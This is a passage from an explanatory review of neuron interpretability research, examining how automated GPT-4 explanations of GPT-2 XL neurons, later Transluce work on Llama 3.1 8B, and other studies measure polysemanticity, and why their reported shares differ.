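GPT-4's explanations had a mean score of 0.15 and explanations written by people had a mean of 0.18, according to the National Taiwan University slides. As correlations, these scores account for about 2% and 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation. OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

Only a small group of neurons did well:

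| Score | Neurons that reach it | Share of all neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1,000 | 0.3% | Lee and colleagues |
| 0.80 | About 1,700 | 0.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| 0.72 | About 4,600 | 1.5% | Atkinson and Feucht |

(The 4,600 assumes that Atkinson and Feucht's 1.5% refers to the whole network.)

OpenAI reports that "over 1,000 neurons" scored 0.8 or more, which is compatible with Huang and colleagues' count of 1,700. Lee and colleagues report that the top 1,000 neurons scored between 0.83 and 0.98, so the rest of the 1,700 must have scored between 0.80 and 0.83.

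Given the mean score, if few scores are negative, at most 43% of neurons can have scored above 0.35, the cut-off Lee and colleagues used to select "interpretable" neurons. The share of neurons that pass could therefore range from under 1% to a few tens of percent, depending on the cut-off.

Scores fall with depth, and most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are in the first few layers. Elhage and colleagues made almost no progress on early neurons in ordinary models, but both findings can be true because 1,000 neurons are a small part of even one or two layers, each of which has 6,400. OpenAI also says most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, so many of them may simply respond to a particular word.

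Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found that scores also fell sharply in larger models, and suggested that this could be because later layers are harder to explain. Researchers have since applied automated scoring to newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

### Two concepts and a perfect score

The simulation score measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, whether the explanation contains one concept or several. Suppose a test has 20 tokens, two about concept A and two about an unrelated concept B. One neuron fires equally on all four, while another fires only on the two about A. The simulator predicts an activation of 1 wherever the explanation applies and 0 elsewhere.

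| Neuron fires on | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | "A or B" | 1.00 |
| A and B | "A" | 0.67 |
| A | "A" | 1.00 |
| A | "A or B" | 0.67 |

For the second row, the average real activation is 4/20 and the average prediction is 2/20. Both are 1 on two of the 20 tokens, so

score = (2/20 − 4/20 × 2/20) / √(4/20 × 16/20 × 2/20 × 18/20) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 0.67

A polysemantic neuron gets a perfect score if its explanation lists everything the neuron responds to, while a monosemantic neuron with too broad an explanation gets 0.67.

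Such lists do occur among the explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues' examples include "verbs related to movement or running out of something" and "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots". The first may come from a neuron that responds to different senses of "run", like Geva and colleagues' neuron for "press".

A neuron with several concepts can also score well if the explanation leaves some out. Suppose that a neuron fires on a share p of tokens, and its explanation correctly predicts a share q of those firings and makes no false predictions. Then

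score = √(q(1 − p) / (1 − pq))

which is close to √q if the neuron fires rarely. An explanation that names one of several equally common concepts would get these scores:

| Concepts the neuron responds to | Share of firings explained | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 44 | 2% | 0.15 |

By the same formula, an explanation can score 0.8 while covering only 64% of the firings in the test, so more than a third could come from something unrelated. The unrelated share could be even higher in practice, because half of the test excerpts come from the top of the neuron's activation range, where one concept often dominates.

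### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron has a positive activation on everything that fits the explanation and on nothing else.

To look for false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on it. To look for missed firings, they searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

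They report precision and recall:

- precision = the share of text fitting the explanation that makes the neuron fire
- recall = the share of text making the neuron fire that fits the explanation

(These are the reverse of the definitions used above for image classifiers.)

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. So even for the best 0.6% of neurons, about a third of the text that should have activated the neuron according to its explanation didn't, and the explanation missed half of the text that did. The explanations do contain information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero.

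Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other explanations. This difference is consistent with GPT-4 being better at describing simple patterns in the text than meanings.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This makes high recall harder to achieve, because a weak response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. It also makes high precision easier to achieve, because even a tiny activation counts as a success, but the neurons still failed to fire on 36% of the examples. The simulation score gives strong activations more weight, so the two tests partly measure different things.

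Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the F1 score and the simulation score was −0.1, so a neuron with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more likely to have an accurate explanation than one with a score of 0.80. The simulation score may still be informative over its whole range. All 300 neurons had high scores, and a correlation within such a narrow band can be close to zero even if neurons that score 0.9 have much better explanations than neurons that score 0.1.

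### Why ten excerpts miss false predictions

Huang and colleagues describe how an inaccurate explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but GPT-4's explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, so its precision would be 0.5 on a test that gave both years equal weight.

The five top excerpts contain "2000", because that is what makes the neuron fire. The simulator correctly predicts a high activation there. The mistake shows up only if "2001" also appears somewhere in the test. If a share f of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

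1 − (1 − f)⁵ ≈ 5f

With f at 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The wrong explanation would then get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that "2001" appears in one of the top excerpts. This is fairly likely, because a passage that mentions 2000 will often mention 2001 too. It would be less likely with two words in the same category that rarely occur together.

EleutherAI illustrates the same problem with a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but the simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. Random text is a weak test of such an explanation because it rarely contains "stop" without one of those words before it. Bills and colleagues knew of this problem, and in their list of contributions they credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first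 noticing that the explanations were too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how the choice of inputs affects whether the correlation detects an overly broad explanation. When they added random labels to make the explanation too broad, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on a uniform sample of inputs, but for only 60% on a sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. They say this effect of sampling is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with high simulation scores.

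The same sample did better in Oikarinen and colleagues' test with missing labels, where the correlation fell for 88% of neurons. That result may not carry over to polysemantic neurons whose explanation names only one concept, because the test deleted labels at random, which affects the top inputs as much as the others. A concept that activates the neuron only weakly may be absent from the top excerpts, and probably from the five random ones too.

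Looking for counterexamples can reduce the problem. OpenAI reports that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. In the National Taiwan University slides, an explanation changes from "all" to "not all" because sentences with "all" alone did not activate the neuron strongly. Such revisions make an explanation more precise, but they may not reveal an unrelated concept, since the counterexamples come from the existing explanation.

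### What else the neurons responded to

When a neuron fires on text that its explanation doesn't cover, the neuron may be polysemantic, or GPT-4 may have described its concept badly. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations with such misses by hand and found examples of both.

GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron also fired for names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on". It often failed to fire for days without "on". The neuron may therefore respond to certain words after "on", which would be one grammatical pattern rather than two unrelated concepts. Because GPT-4's explanation left out "on", it was too broad in including days without "on" and too narrow in excluding the company names.

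In at least six of the 100 cases, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. GPT-4's explanation for one neuron was that it responded to small or minor changes. Huang and colleagues swapped words such as "minor" and "tiny" for "major" and "enormous", and the distribution of activations stayed similar. This neuron probably responds to how big something is, a single concept that the explanation covered only in part.

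Most of the errors, however, involved text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed coherent concepts of its own. Huang and colleagues see this as support for the view that neurons encode a mix of concepts. It is good evidence that polysemanticity is common even among the neurons that GPT-4 explained best, though Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 were polysemantic. Since any positive activation counted, some of the extra concepts may have had very little effect on the model.

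Some explanations are too vague to show whether a neuron has an additional meaning. More than 30% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". If an explanation mentions pizza and related food items, it is unclear whether it covers a neuron that also fires on pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. An exact rule would make errors easier to count, but someone would still have to decide whether a rule with several parts describes one concept.

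### Changing the neurons' values

An explanation can fit a neuron's activations even if the model does not use the neuron the way the explanation suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one input to another.

Given the text "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL predicts 2024. The researchers run the model on this text again, but replace the activations of the chosen neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the information about the year, the prediction should change to 2001. The test score is the share of input pairs for which the prediction changes as expected.

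They grouped neurons whose explanations concerned the same broad concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. Their main groups covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, and tested 256 pairs of inputs per task. They chose neurons in three ways:

| How they chose the neurons | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
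| Highest explanation scores for the concept | About the same as random for most concepts, somewhat better for numbers |
| At random | Low, unless the group was large |
| Activations that tracked the concept in the test inputs | Much higher |

In most cases, using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit would therefore work about as well as choosing at random. The test could have detected a difference, since neurons that tracked the concept did well on it. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

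This result is better evidence about the explanations than about polysemanticity. If hundreds of neurons carry information about the year, each could be monosemantic and replacing any one of them would still have little effect. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers chose the tracking neurons using the test inputs, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from general text. The 80,000 explanations include many with low scores, so the result doesn't show that the best explanations are no more useful than random ones.

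It does weaken the case for reading the explanations as descriptions of what neurons do inside the model. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a polysemantic neuron must affect the behaviour associated with two distinct concepts. The simulation score doesn't test for this, and single neurons in Huang and colleagues' tasks had no detectable effect on the behaviour associated with even one concept.

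### What a low score can mean

OpenAI gives several possible reasons for an explanation's low score. The neuron may be highly polysemantic, responding to too many concepts for a short explanation to cover. It may respond to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed a concept that a person could find.

Concepts missing from the explanations are unlikely to account for an average score of 0.15 on their own. If the explanations and predictions were otherwise perfect, a neuron with that score would have to respond to about 44 equally common concepts, with only one included in its explanation. Some neurons may respond to that many, but errors in the explanation or the simulation could produce the same score with far fewer concepts.

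In one example from the National Taiwan University slides, GPT-4 described a neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored only 0.14. A person found that the neuron responds when there is a typo earlier in the text. GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessive constructions, while the human explanation was that it responds when a pattern breaks. Someone who read only GPT-4's descriptions would probably call both neurons polysemantic, but if the human explanations are right, each responds to a single concept.

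Explanations written by people raised the mean score only from 0.15 to 0.18, so better explanations don't seem to help much on average. That makes it less likely that GPT-4's explanations are the main problem. But people may also miss difficult patterns, and GPT-4 still has to turn their explanations into predictions. According to the slides, a weak simulator will give even an accurate explanation a low score.

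Lee and colleagues found that scores depend on both the prompt and the models used. They tested random GPT-2 XL neurons with GPT-3.5 as both explainer and simulator. The average score was 0.10 with the original prompt and 0.12 with a prompt that showed ordinary text and a list of the strongly activating tokens. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the average was also 0.12 with the original prompt, and none of the new prompts made a significant difference.

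They also retested neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. With new GPT-4 explanations and GPT-3.5 as the simulator, these neurons averaged 0.23. The weaker simulator probably caused part of the drop. Luck may account for another part, since some neurons will have passed 0.35 only because the original ten excerpts happened to suit their explanations.

Human ratings of the explanations were much more favorable than the scores. Five of the paper's authors rated explanations for neurons selected in the same way, and those that GPT-4 wrote with the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. The raters looked at the activations in OpenAI's online viewer and didn't have to predict them, so they may have overlooked errors. Still, a score of 0.23 doesn't show that people can't understand a neuron.

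Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues adjusted random directions in layer 10 to make them easier to explain. These directions reached an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the neurons in the same layer. GPT-4 can therefore explain and simulate some patterns in this layer well, so its limitations can't be the only reason for the neurons' low scores. But the procedure selected for patterns that GPT-4 explains and simulates well. A neuron that detects typos could be just as monosemantic as these directions and still score poorly.

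Other patterns may be hard to describe because they are in the unit's effect on the output. EleutherAI found a sparse autoencoder feature that fires on various function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common, but makes female pronouns such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. Judging by the input alone, an explainer would probably describe this feature as a jumble, and a simulator would have trouble predicting its activations, even though its effect on the output is simple. A neuron could be hard to explain for the same reason.

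Separating these causes would require trying several explanations for the same neuron. A much higher score after adding an unrelated concept would be evidence of polysemanticity, while a much higher score after replacing a list with a single rule would suggest that the original explanation was poor. If no explanation helped, the neuron could still be responding to many concepts, a single concept without a name, or a pattern that the simulator can't follow.

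## Later automated measures on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, describes all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. On a sample of 100 neurons, the descriptions averaged 0.61 under explanation-and-simulation scoring, compared with the 0.15 OpenAI got for GPT-2 XL. At least half of the rise comes from changes to the method, so it isn't good evidence that Llama's neurons are less polysemantic than GPT-2 XL's.

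### Two descriptions for every neuron

A neuron in this model has two sets of input weights, w₁ and w₂. If z is the vector entering the layer, then

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

SiLU barely goes below zero, but w₂ · z can have either sign, so a neuron can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Choi and colleagues collected the inputs that produced the most extreme activations of each sign and described the two sets separately, which makes 917,504 descriptions in total.

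A neuron's positive and negative ends are sometimes related. One neuron has its highest activations on phrases like "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. In other neurons, the two ends have little in common. According to Transluce's descriptions, the positive end of neuron 8600 in layer 25 responds to the word "Times", and the negative end to words that introduce lists or examples. Someone who treats each end as a unit could count two monosemantic units here, while someone who counts whole neurons would find one polysemantic neuron.

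Transluce produced the descriptions as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read 10 to 20 of the most extreme excerpts for a neuron and wrote many candidate descriptions. The excerpts came from chat conversations and web pages.
2. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the simulator, first on randomly chosen candidates. They then trained a second version on the candidates that the first one scored highest.
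3. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each end of 2,000 random neurons, and trained it further on the best one for each. It thereby learned to write the kind of description that scores well.
4. For each end of every neuron in the model, this trained explainer wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. Each score comes from 20 of the most extreme excerpts and five random ones, all of them new to the explainer.

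The whole process cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

Choosing among several candidate explanations can raise a neuron's score a lot. For one neuron in the last layer, GPT-4o-mini suggested "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. It also suggested that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. With only the first suggestion, the neuron would have looked impossible to explain. Some of GPT-2 XL's low scores may have arisen this way.

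To compare the descriptions with human ones, one of the paper's authors described one end of each of 100 random neurons. The author could see the simulator's score and revise, and tried about three descriptions per neuron. Choi and colleagues then scored the best automated and human descriptions on a further set of excerpts, with two different simulators:

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
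|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, following a prompt | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions had an advantage because the researchers could choose from 25 per neuron instead of three. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer. Choi and colleagues warn that it may have learned links between wording and activations that make no sense to people, and so give high scores to descriptions that people would find less useful.

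### Why 0.61 and 0.15 aren't comparable

Both rows of the table cover the same neurons, descriptions and texts. Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted one, the kind Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, lowers the automated score by 0.23, half the gap between 0.61 and 0.15.

Several other differences could account for the rest. Transluce kept the best of 25 descriptions, scored the two ends of each neuron separately, and tested on 20 extreme excerpts and five random ones instead of five of each. It also changed the explainer's prompt to mark the tokens that activated the neuron instead of listing a number beside every token, and found that this alone raised the scores. Even the human descriptions scored much higher than those for GPT-2 XL, at 0.34 with the prompted simulator against 0.18. Choi and colleagues name the model and the choice of texts as possible reasons for the difference.

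The older method's scores fall sharply in larger models, as Atkinson and Feucht also note. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so the older method would probably have given it a lower score. Running Transluce's method on GPT-2 XL would separate the effect of the method from that of the model, but Choi and colleagues report no such test.

Simulation scores in GPT-2 XL fall towards the later layers, while in Llama the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. In Llama's layers 14 to 18 and its last two layers, the scores form two separate peaks. These peaks don't necessarily correspond to monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, because simulation scores can't distinguish between the two.

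The descriptions also cover only the extremes of each neuron's activation range. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and noticed that the neurons most important for a given answer often had activations outside the described range.

### Small circuits in the neuron basis

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Transluce and Stanford, January 2026, revised June 2026) measures how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for a given task. The main task is to continue a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has".

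The researchers took 300 pairs of phrases that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two phrases by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the choice of verb. They kept the neurons with the highest products, which they call a circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activation. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much the model still preferred the right verb:

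faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. They also tried the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should remove the preference if nothing outside the circuit can replace them.

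About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. (A neuron used at two words counts as two.) Earlier comparisons had favoured the features, partly because they used the coordinates of the layer's output, which a further set of weights produces by mixing the neurons together. Circuits made of those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large. The researchers found the same difference in two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, and neurons again came close to the features.

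This is a good reason to take neurons seriously as units of analysis, but it doesn't show that they are monosemantic. Suppose that every task the model can do needs 200 neurons. Its 458,752 neurons could then support about 2,300 tasks without any overlap. If the model can do 10,000 tasks, the average neuron must take part in more than four of them. Some of those tasks would be related, so this isn't an estimate of polysemanticity. It only shows that small circuits and widespread polysemanticity can coexist.

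In one of the paper's case studies, the researchers asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 changed the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL with such an effect on their tasks. But the case study covers only questions about capitals, so the neuron might also do something unrelated on other inputs.

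For the Dallas question, 257 neurons made a large contribution, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions to illustrate the circuit. Because they were looking for clear examples, those 23 (9%) are not an estimate of the interpretable share. The researchers had also removed 12 neurons that appeared at many positions in every circuit, regardless of the task. These 12 might serve many unrelated purposes or a single very general one.

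Another case study, on addition, includes a neuron that looks more polysemantic than it probably is. The researchers gave the model 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each digit. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes when the answer ends in 7, and distinguishes these sums from others almost perfectly. Transluce's description doesn't mention arithmetic, only years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents and history.

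The neuron may simply predict numbers that end in 7, since its description marks it as firing on "201" and "179", just before the final 7. Similarly, a neuron for sums with a 6 in the tens place has a description that mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president from 1963 to 1969. A rater who saw only the texts might reasonably call either neuron polysemantic, because addition and presidential history are unrelated subjects.

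The researchers say their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the automatic descriptions need to improve. The tests also use short, simple prompts, so 200 neurons may not be enough for harder tasks.

### Counting a neuron's modes

Transluce gives one description to each end of a neuron's activation range. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead splits a neuron's behaviour into several "modes" and explains each one.

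GPT-4o first writes several broad explanations of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition. An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and a clustering program groups the similar ones. Each group counts as a mode. GPT-4o then rewrites the explanation for each mode in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

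| Model | Modes per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

(Each range covers the averages of four layers.)

Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which is 1.4% of a layer in Llama. Neurons that fire often probably respond to more things, so these are not averages for typical neurons.

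A mode isn't necessarily a separate concept, either. For neuron 8893 in Llama's layer 5, the method ends up with six modes:

- isolated symbols such as "#", or oddly placed brackets, in code
- the plus sign, especially where it marks a line added to a program
- "#" at the start of a comment in Python
- code with errors
- unfinished code
- the start of a line that begins a comment

Most people would probably call this a single broad concept (computer code), or at most a faceted neuron. GPT-4o's original explanations also included text about calculation, a better candidate for a second concept, but the clustering dropped it. Another neuron in the same layer has three nested modes: the town of Rolla, towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world.

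The clustering groups sentences about the neuron rather than the texts that activate it, so the number of modes depends partly on how GPT-4o words its explanations. The clustering program, HDBSCAN, doesn't return a single cluster by default, and Liu and colleagues don't mention changing that setting. If they didn't, averages of 2.2 to 2.5 would mean that most neurons in Gemma and Qwen got the smallest number of modes the program could find.

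Rewriting the explanations raised the score by 0.05 to 0.06 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models, compared with a version that used the same modes without rewriting. Liu and colleagues compare their method with Transluce's single descriptions only through examples, so they haven't shown that splitting a neuron into modes gives better predictions of its activations.

Even the gain from rewriting may be slightly too high. With up to 40 candidates, some will score well by luck on the texts used to choose between them, and Liu and colleagues don't describe a separate set for the final score. In Transluce's study, scores on the texts used for choosing and on separate texts differed by 0.04 on average, only a little less than the gain in Llama. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the modes may depend on the sample of texts, and that the method is expensive to run on a whole model.

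### Neurons that respond to a word's form

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that many neurons that fire for a word in unrelated senses, such as "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers, respond to the word itself rather than to two separate concepts. They also argue that common measures wrongly count this as evidence of superposition.

They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings, in sentences where human annotators had marked the meaning. For pairs of sentences, they compared the neurons' activations at the chosen word and measured how similar they were. Some pairs shared the word but not the meaning, and others shared the meaning but not the word. They combined the average similarities into a ratio:

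R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

A positive R means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. R is positive in every layer of all nine models tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

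To study individual neurons in GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for "form detectors", the neurons that respond most consistently to a given word and differently to other words. They then compared each neuron's activations for the word's two meanings:

d = |average for meaning A − average for meaning B| / standard deviation within each meaning

They call a neuron sense-blind if d is below 0.5 and sense-selective if it is above 2. Of the form detectors, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

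Ait Hou and Hwa present this as independent support, because they found the form detectors without using the labels for meaning. But a neuron that responded strongly to one meaning of "bank" and weakly to the other would not respond consistently to "bank", so it would rarely qualify as a form detector. A figure as low as 0.1% is therefore almost guaranteed. Sense-selective neurons are rare anyway, at less than 1% of each GPT-2 layer. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report what share of all neurons is sense-blind, so it's hard to tell whether 67.3% is high.

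The share may also be too low. With about ten sentences per meaning, a neuron whose activation didn't depend on meaning would get a d above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time by chance. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so in "the bank of the river", the word "river" can't affect any neuron's activation at "bank". Some neurons may be sense-blind only because the context that would settle the meaning comes later.

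A neuron can also be sense-blind without detecting any particular word. Ait Hou and Hwa's example of a sense-blind sparse autoencoder feature fires for both meanings of 232 different words and on 47.5% of all inputs. It can't be a detector for any one word, because it fires on words as different as "church" and "kick". It might well be polysemantic, although Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes the form of words.

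Whether a true "bank" neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues let their raters accept a single word as a rule, so the neuron would count as interpretable. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, it would have to affect the model's behaviour for both meanings to count as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa held groups of 142 neurons at their average activation and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting text. Holding sense-blind neurons constant hardly changed the results for either meaning, while holding sense-selective ones constant mostly worsened predictions for the meaning they respond to. This suggests that the sense-blind neurons would not meet Barez and colleagues' definition. However, all the effects were small, and holding random neurons constant sometimes changed the results by more.

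The 67.3% is a share of the neurons that detect a word's form, not of the neurons flagged as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from it that the neurons flagged by common measures are mostly word detectors, but most flagged neurons might still not be form detectors at all. They also report that about 57% of the input pairs activating a flagged neuron share a word, but this figure applies only to words with several meanings, which they selected for the test.

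Ait Hou and Hwa's corrected measure lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if the neuron is a form detector. In GPT-2, the correction removes the flag from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and from 10.4% on average across layers. If a measure had flagged 60% of neurons, this would lower the share to between 54% and 56%. Ait Hou and Hwa consider the correction conservative because it covers only the top 50 form detectors for each word. It also requires text with labelled meanings, so researchers can't yet apply it to the ordinary text that most studies use.

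## Why the figures differ: rater, dataset and threshold

The published shares range from 0.6% to 100%, partly because they include different outcomes. The last column of the table shows which of the four outcomes (one concept, several, none found, or never active) each share includes.

| Study and model | Neurons | Inputs | Judge | Cut-off | Share | Outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
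| Bau and colleagues: AlexNet, scenes | 256 in conv5 | Strongest photographs | Crowd workers | A valid description | 76% | One concept, or several if the description lists them |
| MIT CSAIL: AlexNet, scenes | 256 in conv5 | Labelled photographs, top 0.5% of activations | Formula | IoU of 0.04 | 39% | One concept or several |
| Mu and Andreas: ResNet-18, scenes | 128 in the last convolutional layer | Scene photographs, top 0.5% of activations | Authors | Any unrelated concept | 31% | Several concepts |
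| La Rosa and colleagues: image classifier | 128 | Photographs, whole activation range | Authors | Any unrelated concept | About 85% | Several concepts |
| Gale and colleagues: AlexNet, objects | 2,239 in fc7 | Strongest photographs | Formula | Precision of 0.9 | 0.6% | One concept, if it is also a class |
| Jermyn and colleagues: toy network | 1,024 | Each known feature alone | Formula | r of 0.999 | 50% | One concept |
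| Geva and colleagues: 16-layer language model | 160 | 25 strongest prefixes | One expert per neuron | A pattern in 3 of 25 | 100% | One concept or several |
| Elhage and colleagues: ordinary models, 1 to 40 layers | 240 | About 20 strongest snippets | Three authors | One rule for 80% | About 35% | One concept, at least in strong firings |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues: BERT | 25 | Ten strongest sentences in one corpus | Two annotators | Any pattern | 80% | One concept or several |
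| Bricken and colleagues: one-layer model | Some of 162 units | Whole activation range | One author | More than 8 of 14 points | At most 50% | One concept, or several if the interpretation lists them |
| Ye and colleagues: Gemma-2-2B | 50 in layer 13 | Ten strongest texts | One author | A clear pattern | 28% | One concept |
| Bills and colleagues: GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | Five strongest excerpts, five random | GPT-4 | Score of 0.8 | 0.6% | One concept or several |

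The table leaves out results reported only as an average, such as those from Zimmermann and colleagues' two-choice test and Transluce's scores for Llama. Only Mu and Andreas, and La Rosa and colleagues, counted polysemantic neurons directly. The other figures in the table are shares of neurons that passed a test.

### How far the cut-off moves the share

Suppose that a network has 1,000 neurons, and that we know how much of each neuron's strong activity its main concept explains. (The numbers are made up.)

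| Strong firings that the main concept explains | Neurons |
|---|---|
| At least 95% | 200 |
| 80% to 95% | 150 |
| 50% to 80% | 250 |
| Less than 50% | 400 |

The interpretable share is 20% with a cut-off of 95%, 35% with a cut-off of 80%, and 60% with a cut-off of 50%. Geva and colleagues' rule of three prefixes in 25 amounts to a cut-off of 12%, which many of the remaining 400 neurons might also pass. The same network could therefore produce almost any share in the table, depending on the cut-off.

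The number of images shown to the rater also affects the estimate. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a set of images and asked whether a single visual feature explained why a neuron fired in all of them. If the images were random draws from the neuron's strong firings, and the main concept explained a share c of those firings, the neuron would pass this test on k images with probability cᵏ. The next table applies this formula to the 1,000 neurons, assuming that the main concept explains 98%, 88%, 65% and 30% of firings in the four groups.

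| Images shown | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 7% |

Dravid and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 images and found that the monosemantic share fell with more images. But it began to level off at around 20, whereas in the calculation it halves between 20 and 50. GPT-5.4 may have missed an odd image or two despite its instructions, and there may also be few real neurons with a main concept that explains most but not all of their strongest firings.

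A rule that tolerates exceptions is less sensitive to the number of examples, but it still misclassifies neurons near the cut-off. Under Anthropic's 80% rule, a neuron passes if its main concept explains at least 16 of 20 snippets. A neuron whose true rate is 75% should fail but would pass 41% of the time, and one whose true rate is 85% should pass but would fail 17% of the time.

### How many neurons, and which ones

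If raters find 35% of 60 randomly chosen neurons interpretable, the standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 60) ≈ 0.062

and the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 47%. This is the uncertainty for one of Anthropic's models, since the researchers drew 60 neurons from each. Pooling the four ordinary models with up to 40 layers gives 240 neurons and an interval of about 29% to 41%.

Some of the differences in the first table could therefore be luck. Ye and colleagues' 28% comes from only 50 neurons, so its confidence interval is roughly 16% to 40%. It isn't good evidence that Gemma's neurons are less interpretable than those in Anthropic's models. But luck can't explain Geva and colleagues' 100%. If only 95% of the neurons in their model had a pattern, the chance of finding a pattern in all 160 would be about 0.03%.

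These intervals apply only to the population the researchers sampled. Dravid and colleagues show how much the choice of population matters by separating out what they call Rosetta Neurons. They ran the same inputs through two independently trained models and compared every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted a pair as Rosetta Neurons if each neuron was the other's closest match, judged by the correlation between their activations.

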